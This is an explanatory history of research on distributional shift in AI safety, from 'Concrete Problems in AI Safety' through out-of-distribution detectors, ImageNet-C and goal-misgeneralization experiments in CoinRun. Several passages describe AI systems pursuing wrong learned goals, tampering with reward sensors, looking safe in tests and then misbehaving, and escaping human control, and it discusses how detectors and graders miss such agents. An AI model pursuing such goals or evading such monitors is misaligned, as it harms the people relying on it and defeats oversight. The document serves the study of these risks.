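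A system that detects an unfamiliar input could ask a person for help. But when the output is complex, such as a long sentence, it may be unclear what the system should ask, and in an emergency there may be no time for an answer. Control engineers had methods for acting cautiously, such as reachability analysis, which limits a system to actions from which a known, conservative policy can still return it to safety. As far as Amodei and colleagues knew, nobody had yet combined these methods with the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

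A system that acts in the world can also reduce its own uncertainty. A robot that can't understand a speaker can move closer, and one unsure about a chemical reaction can first try it under controlled conditions. Amodei and colleagues considered this mostly unexplored, partly because the environments in which researchers trained agents were too simple to reward such behavior.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" framed the whole problem of distributional shift in terms of contracts in software engineering, which specify what a component will do and under what conditions. Most machine learning systems come with an implicit contract that they will work well if the training and deployment distributions are identical. That condition is hard to check and rarely holds. The contract for a partially specified model only requires the distributions to match in the respects that the model describes.

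### The proposed speech experiment

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a demonstration project in which researchers would train a state-of-the-art speech recognizer on a standard dataset and test it on other data, such as noisy and accented speech. The recognizer's confidence would have to be well calibrated on all the test sets, even if its transcripts were poor, without any loss of performance on the original data. The larger aim was a method that could estimate a model's performance on new data in many tasks, including computer vision and judging whether a text is positive or negative. The paper also suggested having an agent interpret speech as part of a larger task, so that it would have to decide how to respond to its own uncertainty.

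This was a sensible first test because a recognizer would have to detect the change in conditions to pass. With the error rates in the earlier example, it would have to report an average confidence of about 98% on quiet speech and 70% on noisy speech. It could still pass without distinguishing good transcripts of noisy speech from bad ones.

Amodei and colleagues also wrote that systems that only make recommendations to people, "such as speech systems", usually have limited potential to cause harm. They thought safety problems would become more important because of three trends: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards; more complex agents and environments; and more autonomy. A calibrated speech recognizer would be a useful product, but researchers would learn little about autonomous systems from the experiment until they extended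 it to agents.

### One agenda for near and distant risks

The paper's introduction mentions superintelligence mostly to set it aside. Amodei and colleagues wrote that people "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that doing so can lead to speculation that lacks precision. They still expected research on practical problems in current systems to help against a broad range of risks, "both short- and long-term". Olah's (2016) launch post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the problems minor at present but important for future systems.

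The presentation appealed to people on both sides of the debate about long-term risk. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly criticized worries about such risk, said that the right people were asking the right questions. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the paper on behalf of the Future of Life Institute as relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) noted that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research could be done at the time, and a list of experiments was a good answer to them. But approval from both sides isn't evidence that the research would serve both near-term and long-term safety.

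Olah later described the paper as "almost a kind of political project". In heuristi.ca's *Building Anthropic*, a transcript of a conversation among the founders of the AI company Anthropic, he recalled that the aim was to collect problems that people would accept as reasonable and to find credible authors at several institutions. Many of the problems were already in the literature. He talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper. Distributional shift suited this aim well because, as the paper describes, it already had a sizable body of work, whereas reward hacking and side effects had received much less attention. Its familiarity probably helped it onto the list, in addition to any connection with catastrophe.

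Amodei explained the link between near and distant risks more fully in the interview that Conn published. He thought the scenarios of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written a book about superintelligence, were largely what would happen if a system more powerful than humans had the problems in the paper. He hoped that work on current versions of these problems would "shed light" on later ones. He also valued problems that let researchers test an idea, find out which part was wrong and try again.

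This argument depends on later failures resembling the earlier ones. Amodei mentioned side effects and reward hacking in particular before adding that all five problems were relevant. The link is clear for those two, because a more capable system will pursue a wrong objective more effectively. It is less clear for distributional shift, because the paper treats it as a problem of mistaken beliefs. Such a system could still cause a catastrophe if it controlled something important enough, or if people relied on it to monitor a more dangerous system. But Steinhardt had argued in 2015 that a system can detect and correct false beliefs more easily than wrong values. If he was right, more capable systems might overcome much of this problem without special help. The paper's classification also leaves out goal misgeneralization, in which the problem after a shift is a wrong goal rather than a mistaken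 belief.

The methods would also have to work on future systems. Importance weighting and unsupervised risk estimation, like Dietterich's alarm threshold, need a sample of inputs from p*, and nobody can collect one for AI systems that don't exist yet. Varied training, anomaly detectors and conservative fallback policies don't need such a sample, so they are better candidates for reducing long-term risk, although developers can't test them beforehand on the situations that matter most.

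Amodei's process of trial and correction works best if failures appear early and do limited damage. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a case where they might not. A future system trained with rewards might discover that it could get the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that records the reward. Only a sophisticated system with a lot of real-world data could find and carry out such a plan, so the system might look safe in every test and then misbehave when the stakes are higher.

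The short-term benefits also complicate the case for charitable funding. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a well-calibrated speech system "would obviously have practical value". If so, companies have a reason to pay for the research themselves, and a donor's money may add little. A donor would need reason to think companies were neglecting the part of the research that matters for catastrophic risk.

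### Karnofsky's endorsement

The day after the paper's release, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, recommended it in a short post of the same title. He said the paper would give readers a sense of how tractable the risks were and what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. He also disclosed that four of the six authors were "friends and technical advisors" of the organization.

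Karnofsky had explained his interest in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* earlier in 2016. He put the chance that an AI system as transformative as the industrial revolution would arrive within 20 years at 10% or more. He thought an accident with such a system could be a global catastrophe, although he did not consider this very likely and did not think the risk applied to the AI systems of the time. One possible cause was a failure to "detect and respond to major context changes". His list of useful research included robustness to large changes in a system's inputs, or at least the ability to detect them. So distributional shift was on Open Philanthropy's list before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, and Karnofsky added a link to the paper three days after its release.

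He gave several reasons why such work might help, even though the dangerous systems did not exist yet. Researchers might find solutions that directly reduced the risk, or early versions of them. They might also clarify what properties a safe system should have. Finally, concrete problems would attract people to the field, who could work on later risks even if the early research turned out to be useless. Olah's later assessment is most consistent with this last reason. He said that the problems had not held up very well and were "not really the right problems", but that the paper had been important for building a consensus that safety deserved attention. He was talking about the whole list, not distributional shift in particular.

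The endorsement is weak evidence of the paper's merits, because Open Philanthropy was working with its technical advisors to decide which problems mattered most, and four advisors had helped write the paper's list of such problems. Karnofsky had listed an "echo chamber" among his main reservations. To reduce this risk, his team had asked to speak with 35 AI researchers outside its network, making a particular effort to find skeptics, and had spoken with 25 of them. Most were generally supportive, but few had spent much time on the subject, and the conversations took place before the paper appeared.

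However, the post was a clear signal to anyone who wanted a grant. Distributional shift already had a large literature, so many researchers could present their existing work as a contribution to the new agenda. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy worried about proposals of this kind.

### Raji and Dobbe's criticism

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) criticized the agenda for paying too little attention to accidents that had already happened. They compared real cases with three of its problems: safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight. They did not examine distributional shift or reward hacking, but two of their cases involve systems that failed to recognize what was in front of them.

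In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and its driver died in the crash. In both cases, US accident investigators concentrated on the people and organizations involved. The Uber operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check on operators afterward but rarely did, and the investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot, and the car's system for checking his attention worked poorly. Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers should study engineering practice and real accidents, and should give the people affected by a system a say in what counts as safe.

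The advice to ask a person for help with unfamiliar inputs only works if someone is ready to act on the detector's warning. Both cars in these cases already had a person at the wheel whose job was to take over.

The third case comes close to distributional shift, although Raji and Dobbe discuss it under scalable oversight. A Texas cancer center spent $62 million over five years on an adviser for doctors based on IBM's Watson software. Because of privacy laws, the software learned from official guidelines and published studies instead of patient records. In 2018, experts revised the lung cancer guidelines to include a new drug for tumors with a particular mutation, based on trials with 55 patients, of whom four had lung cancer. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. This can't be why the center dropped the tool, since Raji and Dobbe's source for that decision dates from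 2017, but it illustrates the weakness of the covariate shift assumption. The right treatment had changed even though the patients were the same as before. Importance weighting would not have helped, and a detector for unusual patients would have had nothing to detect.

Amodei and colleagues had not claimed that technical research was enough. They supported work on policy, fairness and security, and wrote that good methods against side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about each system. Technical faults also mattered in the two crashes. If the Uber car had recognized the woman, or had slowed down when it could not identify what was ahead, its operator might not have needed to intervene. Many accidents happen only when several things go wrong together, and fixing any one of them can prevent the accident. Raji and Dobbe called their paper an initial investigation,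 and its few selected cases can't establish how often organizations are more to blame than algorithms.

Their criticism is harder to answer when it concerns the expected short-term benefits. Amodei and colleagues assumed that better technical methods would make current systems safer, but Uber already had a way to monitor its operators and seldom used it. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe, who trained as a control engineer, renewed the argument for studying whole organizations. The argument also applies to catastrophic risk. Karnofsky had warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful AI might not take enough precautions, and such an institution could ignore a correct warning from its own anomaly detector.

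## Two research lines after 2016: detection benchmarks and systems that pursue the wrong goal

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called for systems that perform well under distributional shift and detect when they perform badly. Over the next few years, most researchers who worked on this studied image, text and speech classifiers. They built detectors, as well as benchmarks to measure progress. A smaller group, concerned with much more capable future systems, studied what researchers now call goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal. Both groups called their subject robustness, although solving one problem may not help solve the other.

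### Low confidence as a warning

Four months after the agenda appeared, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a detector that works with an ordinary classifier and needs no further training. Citing Amodei and colleagues, they wrote that estimating a model's errors was of great concern to AI safety. They also worried, more practically, that confident misdiagnoses might keep machine learning out of medicine. Their paper acknowledges some graphics processors from the chipmaker Nvidia but no grant.

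Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low. The classifier computes a raw score for each class it was trained to recognize. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the only classes are cat, dog and horse. A clear photo of a cat gets scores of 4, 1 and 0, so the probability of "cat" is 54.6 / (54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or 94%. A photo of an airplane gets 2, 1 and 0, so its highest probability is 67%. With a threshold of 80%, the detector would flag the airplane and accept the cat.

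The exponential grows so fast that a modest difference in scores produces high confidence. If the airplane's top score had been 4, the classifier's confidence would have been as high for the airplane as for the cat, and the detector would have missed the airplane.

Hendrycks and Gimpel compared detectors without choosing a threshold by using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar photos have top probabilities of 99%, 94% and 70%, and two unfamiliar ones have 80% and 55%. The unfamiliar photo has the lower probability in five of the six possible familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

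Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and tested whether its top probability could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes. The AUROC was 95%, even though the top probability for the scenes averaged 72%. A classifier of handwritten digits labeled random noise as digits with 91% confidence on average. The probabilities were badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, but they were usually even higher on familiar ones, so the detector could still tell the two apart. It did much worse on unfamiliar data that resembled the training data. For a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC on blog text was only 61%.

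The paper also included an experiment similar to the speech experiment that Amodei and colleagues had proposed, although it tested the ranking of inputs rather than calibration. Hendrycks and Gimpel added background noise from streets, trains and restaurants to clean recordings. In one speech recognizer, the noise more than doubled the errors, and the AUROC was between 98% and 100%. In a second recognizer of a different design, the noise raised the error rate only from 29.7% to 30.4%, and the AUROC was between 68% and 94%. The top probability seems to reflect how hard an input is for the classifier, so it gives the detector little information about unfamiliar inputs that the classifier handles well.

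*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes its method as still hard to beat five years later. Other methods did beat it on particular tests. In one test, the method from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), by Shiyu Liang, Li and Srikant, cut the share of unfamiliar images that went undetected from 34.7% to 4.3%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. But the researchers tuned their method separately for each source of unfamiliar images, which is impossible when the source isn't known in advance.

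### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks next worked with Thomas Dietterich, whose 2015 grant had paid for research on unfamiliar objects. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained classifiers to be unsure about known unusual inputs, hoping they would also be unsure about new ones. They said they wanted a deployed system to be able to flag such inputs for a person or switch to a more conservative policy. They thanked the Future of Life Institute for a grant, probably Dietterich's.

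The method gives a classifier a second task. It keeps learning from labeled images in its own classes, but it also sees a large collection of other images, for which the right response is to give every class the same probability. With ten classes, that is 10% each. Training minimizes the sum

classification error + λ × penalty for unequal probabilities on the oddities,

where λ sets the importance of the second task (0.5 for images). The researchers tested the detectors on unfamiliar images from other datasets, so a classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing the oddities it had seen.

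For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the outlier images came from a collection of 80 million small images from the web. The average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar images, the share of familiar images wrongly flagged fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The improvement also carried over to quite different anomalies. For example, a classifier of house numbers could detect emojis after exposure to ordinary photographs.

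The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. The researchers got nearly the same results using only 50,000 of the web images. When they made outliers by adding noise to normal images, the classifier memorized the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. A classifier also hardly improved when all its outliers came from ten classes of everyday objects and animals.

The test sets contained one unfamiliar image for every five familiar ones. At that ratio, the CIFAR-10 result means outlier exposure raised the share of alarms that were real from about 35% to 67%. If only one image in 1,000 were unfamiliar, about 1% of the alarms would be real even after the improvement. The AUROC doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also reported a measure that does, but only for the test sets' ratio.

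The field has since produced dozens of detectors. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared nearly 40 methods on a large image dataset and tested whether detectors could flag new kinds of object while accepting familiar objects in a new style. But in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the whole approach has a flaw that better scoring rules, larger models and outlier exposure don't fix. A classifier learns only the features that help it distinguish its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues trained one on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. It had never needed to distinguish cats from dogs, and a detector based on its internal features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

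In another test, Li and colleagues gave a simple detector an unfair advantage by training it on the internal features of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images. It still couldn't separate them reliably on difficult datasets, so the features lacked some of the necessary information. In other cases the features contained the information, but the useful ones varied with the anomaly, so nobody could select them in advance. Li and colleagues still describe the 2016 baseline as highly competitive, so nine years of benchmark research had produced less progress on the basic problem than one might expect from the number of new methods.

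### ImageNet-C and relative robustness

Dietterich and Hendrycks also created a benchmark for the other half of the agenda's goal, performing well on unfamiliar inputs. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), they took the test photographs of ImageNet, the standard collection for recognizing objects, and damaged them in 15 ways, including blur, snow, fog, noise and heavy compression. Each type of damage had five levels of severity, so the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, contained 75 versions of the test set. Researchers were not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark was meant to measure performance on new ones. The paper presents this kind of robustness as essential for safety-critical applications, and it too acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

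The main measure is the corruption error. For each type of corruption, it divides a network's total errors across the five severities by those of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. Averaging over the 15 types gives AlexNet a score of 100, and lower scores are better. However, a network can improve its score just by getting better at recognizing objects in general, so the relative corruption error counts only the additional errors that corruption causes.

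Suppose an old network gets 40% of clean images wrong and 80% of foggy ones, while a new network gets 20% and 60% wrong. The new network's corruption error for fog is 60/80, or 75, which looks like clear progress. But fog costs each network 40 percentage points, so the relative corruption error is still 100. The results for real networks were similar at first:

| Network | Error on clean images | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
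|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Accuracy on damaged images rose a great deal from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, but the drop in accuracy caused by the damage did not shrink. The newer and larger ResNeXt networks did reduce that drop, although their designers had been pursuing ordinary accuracy. This raised the possibility that such benchmarks partly measure general capability, which researchers later tested. Researchers still use ResNet-50 as a test case alongside a newer design, the vision transformer, and Li and colleagues tested detectors on both in 2025.

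ImageNet-C measures average performance over corruptions that its makers chose because they are common in real photographs. This makes it a good test for a camera on a car or in a factory. It contains no actions or goals, so it can't test whether a system would use accurate vision to pursue the wrong goal.

### Where DeepMind drew the line

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* quotes their view that the three areas are broad enough to be useful for classifying research. Specification means making a system's behavior match what its operators really want. Robustness means keeping the system within safe limits when conditions change, and assurance means being able to monitor and control it while it runs. CSET, a policy research center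 at Georgetown University, later used the same three categories. An anomaly detector fits under robustness if it triggers a safe response, or under assurance if it alerts an operator.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an earlier DeepMind paper, had a sharper test for telling two of the categories apart. It presented small simulated worlds, each with a reward that the system could observe and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. A world posed a specification problem if the two differed and a robustness problem if they were the same. The paper classed distributional shift as a robustness problem.

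The test classifies failures by the reward function the designers wrote, without considering what the system learned from it. A system trained with a perfect reward function could still learn the wrong goal, and the test would count this as a robustness problem. The same category would then include both a classifier that makes errors in fog and a capable system that pursues the wrong goal.

Pushmeet Kohli, a senior DeepMind scientist, was thinking of something closer to the classifier. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he treated robustness as part of making AI work at all, just as the people who build a bridge are also responsible for keeping it from falling down. On this view, robustness research and product development are largely the same work.

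### Ambiguous examples and worst cases

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began by considering future AI systems. Jessica Taylor, who led its new project on machine learning, gave a talk in 2016 that MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The project assumed that systems smarter than humans might arrive within a couple of decades and might resemble the machine learning systems of 2016. One of its problems was "inductive ambiguity identification", which means noticing when the training data don't determine the answer to a new case.

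In Taylor's example, a classifier learns to recognize cats from pictures of house cats and dogs. The pictures can't show whether a wild cat counts as a cat. A rule based on face shape might include wild cats and a rule based on size might exclude them, although both fit every training picture. A classifier that learned the face rule could be very confident that a lion is a cat, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector would then accept its answer. Taylor wanted the system to notice that another reasonable rule gave a different answer, and to ask a person.

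She described an existing method of this kind called KWIK learning, for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps a set of models that have done well so far. If their predictions for a new input differ by no more than a small amount ε, it answers. Otherwise it flags the case as ambiguous, receives the true label and drops the models that now look wrong. With ε set to 0.1, it would flag the lion if one model gave it a 95% chance of being a cat and another gave it 5%. The learner fails if any answer is off by more than ε, so the aim is to stay within that limit while requesting as few labels as possible.

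A learner can achieve this with high probability for a small set of models or a simple linear one. But the guarantee assumes that the set contains the correct model from the start. MIRI considered that assumption unrealistic because the real world is too complicated to fit in any system's set of hypotheses. The Stanford geography system from the first grant round, which answered only when all its candidate rules agreed, depended on a similar assumption.

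Taylor was working on a weaker requirement, the "grain of truth" condition. If an ideal observer would give a hypothesis probability P, the system must give it at least P/k, for some fixed number k. With k = 5, a hypothesis to which the ideal observer would give 10% must get at least 2% from the system. Her early results suggested that a system meeting this condition could perform fairly well and avoid catastrophic behavior in some settings, but she presented this as unfinished research.

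Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", focused on worst-case performance. In essays such as "Learning with Catastrophes" (2016) and "Worst-case guarantees" (2019), he considered failures so bad that they must not happen even once. If a system makes ten million decisions a year and behaves terribly in one in a million, it will make about ten terrible decisions a year, but a test of 10,000 decisions would reveal none of them 99% of the time. A bank could tolerate ten bad answers a year from a voice assistant, but even one such failure would be unacceptable in a system able to do irreversible damage.

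Average scores such as the AUROC and the corruption error do little to rule out catastrophic failures. Christiano suggested that a "red team" search for situations in which a system would behave catastrophically, so that developers could train it on them before deploying it. This protects only against situations that the red team can find or simulate.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explained in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* how a system might fail in this way. Training is an optimization process that searches for a model with a high score, and the model it finds might itself be an optimizer that searches for actions to achieve its own objective. Training favors models that behave well on the training data, but many objectives can lead to that behavior. In a new situation, the model might keep its ability to plan but use it for an objective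 that no longer matches the intended one.

The usual analogy is with evolution, which in effect selected humans for having descendants. Humans came to care about food and love, which used to go along with having descendants, and many now use contraception. The analogy makes the argument easy to grasp, but it isn't evidence about neural networks. In 2019 nobody had demonstrated the failure in an experiment designed to isolate it.

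### The CoinRun experiment

The first experiments used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) had introduced the game to measure how well trained agents handle new levels. John Schulman, another author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", co-wrote the paper. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they like. In every level, the character starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right.

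In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels of a video game for 200 million time steps. Its only input was the pixels on the screen, and its only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin. It became good at the game, including on levels it had not trained on. The researchers then put the coin in random places.

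The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided monsters and jumped over obstacles, so it had not lost its skill. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always required the same actions, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization, a name Rohin Shah of DeepMind proposed. They had called it "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of their paper. It was a robustness problem by the test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, because the agent was rewarded for getting the coin, which was what the designers wanted.

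Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that always moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may have come only from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. Sometimes the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

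Langosco and colleagues then tried to find out what goal the agent had learned. Their training method uses two linked networks, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that predicts future reward. In a test with 950 images, the critic's predictions were highest at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no significant difference, so the critic seemed to assign the most value to reaching the wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through, away from the place with the highest predicted reward. The actor and the critic had learned different wrong goals.

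Langosco and colleagues proposed a test for whether such a simple agent has a goal. It compares how well two kinds of explanation predict the agent's path, one in which the agent is trying to reach some place and one in which it is following fixed habits with no aim. In a small grid world, the first explanation was millions of times better at predicting the path of a simulated agent that went straight to the goal's old location. For an agent that wandered around lost, the test gave only a 7% probability that it was pursuing a goal. The test takes too much computation to use in complex environments, so the claim that the CoinRun agent has a goal is based on watching what it did.

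Another of their games is closer to the usual worries about powerful AI. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so picking up every key helped it earn more. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent pursued keys as if they were the goal, going out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

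Langosco and colleagues explicitly linked their research to advanced AI that could escape human control. They argued that an incompetent system can only cause accidents, whereas a capable one with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Their funding came from Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Camp, a program for newcomers to the field, and one author also received support from an effective altruism fund and the German Research Foundation. They thanked Hendrycks for comments on a draft, so the two lines of research were not completely separate.

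The experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen in small networks, but not that it is common or that it would survive much broader training. As Langosco and colleagues point out, the experiments also don't demonstrate learned optimization. A network can pursue the wrong goal through simple learned reactions, without any internal search for plans.

### Would a detector have caught it?

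A level with a moved coin is out of distribution, so in principle an anomaly detector could have helped without any information about goals. It would only have had to detect something unusual and request help before the agent passed the coin. But each single frame of the game looks ordinary. The coin takes up a few pixels, and because every level is new, the background, platforms and monsters also differ from anything in training, so the detector has to pick out the one difference that matters.

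The second speech recognizer in Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper suggests another difficulty with relying on low confidence, which was a weak signal there because the noise hardly affected performance. Moving the coin likewise left the CoinRun agent able to keep running right.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on normal levels and an expert agent on levels with moved coins. When a detector raised an alarm, the expert chose the next move. Five of the detectors measured how unsure the first agent was about its move. One of these five used the highest probability the agent gave to any move, following Hendrycks and Gimpel's method. The team ran each detector on 1,000 levels and compared results at equal rates of asking for help.

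Asking for help always worked better than never asking. But with the five confidence-based detectors, the agent rarely asked when it met the coin. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, where the coin should have been, after it had already made the mistake. In this game, asking late loses only some points, but it would be of little use if the mistake were irreversible.

The team also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns a compact description of normal data and measures how far each new input lies from it. It did slightly better than the confidence scores when given the raw images, and clearly better when given the agent's internal representation of them. No method beat asking for help at random moments, which worked much better than the confidence-based requests and about as well as Deep SVDD, probably because it brought in the expert early in the level.

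To see whether a better detector was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two on the test levels, which would be cheating in a real application. The detector given raw images asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't, so the images contained the necessary information. The detector given the agent's internal representation asked more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's network probably didn't represent the coin at all, because detecting it had never affected the reward.

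Li and colleagues found the same weakness in image classifiers, which discard whatever their training task doesn't require. This is a serious problem for any detector that relies on the system it is supposed to check. It may be less serious for networks with broader training, whose internal states contain much more information. Researchers have since built detectors that read the internal states of language models, and results from a single small game can't settle how well those would work. But Trinh and colleagues' results are evidence against the assumption that progress on detection benchmarks automatically helps with systems that pursue the wrong goal.

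The two lines also differ in how researchers define safety. Liu and colleagues set out to connect distributional shift with AI safety in their survey. They focus on security, fairness, trustworthiness and wide access to AI research, and do not include systems that pursue the wrong goal among their main categories.

### Remedies for ambiguous goals

More varied training helped more than the detectors did. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to find them anywhere in the level. In a maze game, though, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the reward over a fairly large area before the agent stopped relying on its location. In each case, the researchers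 already knew which feature had misled the agent, but for a complex real task, nobody has a list of all the features that happen to go along with success.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a more systematic way of choosing training levels. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. Suppose an agent that always runs right trains on three levels. On the first, the coin is at the end and the agent gets all 10 points, so its regret is 0. On the second, the coin is off its path and it gets 0 of a possible 10, so its regret is 10. On the third, the coin is unreachable and the best possible reward is 0, so its regret is 0.

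An agent trained to maximize its worst-case reward, much as in Percy Liang's minimax optimization from the first grant round, gains nothing by improving, because its reward on the impossible level is 0 whatever it does. An agent trained to minimize its largest regret has to learn to get the coin on the second level, where its regret is 10. The paper shows that maximizing worst-case reward can still allow goal misgeneralization, and that minimizing the largest regret is necessary to rule it out under every possible shift. But this training can correct a wrong goal only if the possible levels include one that exposes it.

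Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI used an approach close to MIRI's idea of identifying ambiguity. Their program processed 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving rewards, and produced two candidate goals that both fitted the training data, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person compared one picture for each goal and chose the coin. After more training, the agent collected it in 71.70% of the test levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. When nobody made the choice and the agent pursued both goals at once, the figure was 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to build on. Like importance weighting, the method needs a sample from the new situation before the system has to act there.

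Better labels would not remove the ambiguity about what a system learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system whose training labels are always correct. The system might learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they produce different labels on inputs that would fool the engineer.

By 2026 researchers were studying goal misgeneralization in language models as well as in small games. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links it to the newer finding that further training on a narrow topic, such as harmful advice, can make a model behave badly on many unrelated topics. Developers also have tools that CoinRun researchers lacked, including models that grade each step of another model's reasoning. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the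 evidence for these graders comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step separately. That evidence does not show that graders can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task, where each step may look ordinary, as each frame does in CoinRun.

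## The 2020 dispute over whether robustness research reduces existential risk

In November 2020, Andrew Critch, a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which rated ten areas of AI research by how much they were likely to help humanity survive. OOD robustness scored 1 out of 10, tying for last place. Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which had listed distributional shift as a safety problem, objected in the comments, as did Rohin Shah. Much of the argument was about how companies decide a product is ready for release.

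Helpfulness, in these ratings, depends on what people will probably do with an area's results, including harmful uses. Educational value is what someone worried about extinction would learn by working in the area. Neglect compares an area's technical progress with the progress Critch thought necessary, so even a fashionable area can be neglected. These are five of his ten areas, with all scores out of 10:

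| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimizing side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had deferred to almost nobody in choosing them. The falling neglect score suggests that he would have seen a stronger case for charitable funding in 2015, at the time of the first grants, than in 2020. He thought robustness had been somewhat neglected in reinforcement learning, and he partly credited the growth of AI safety for the improvement there.

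### Safety and existential safety

Critch defined AI safety as getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, including self-driving car crashes. He defined AI existential safety as preventing risks from AI that are morally comparable to human extinction or worse. He considered both worthwhile but objected to calling them by the same name.

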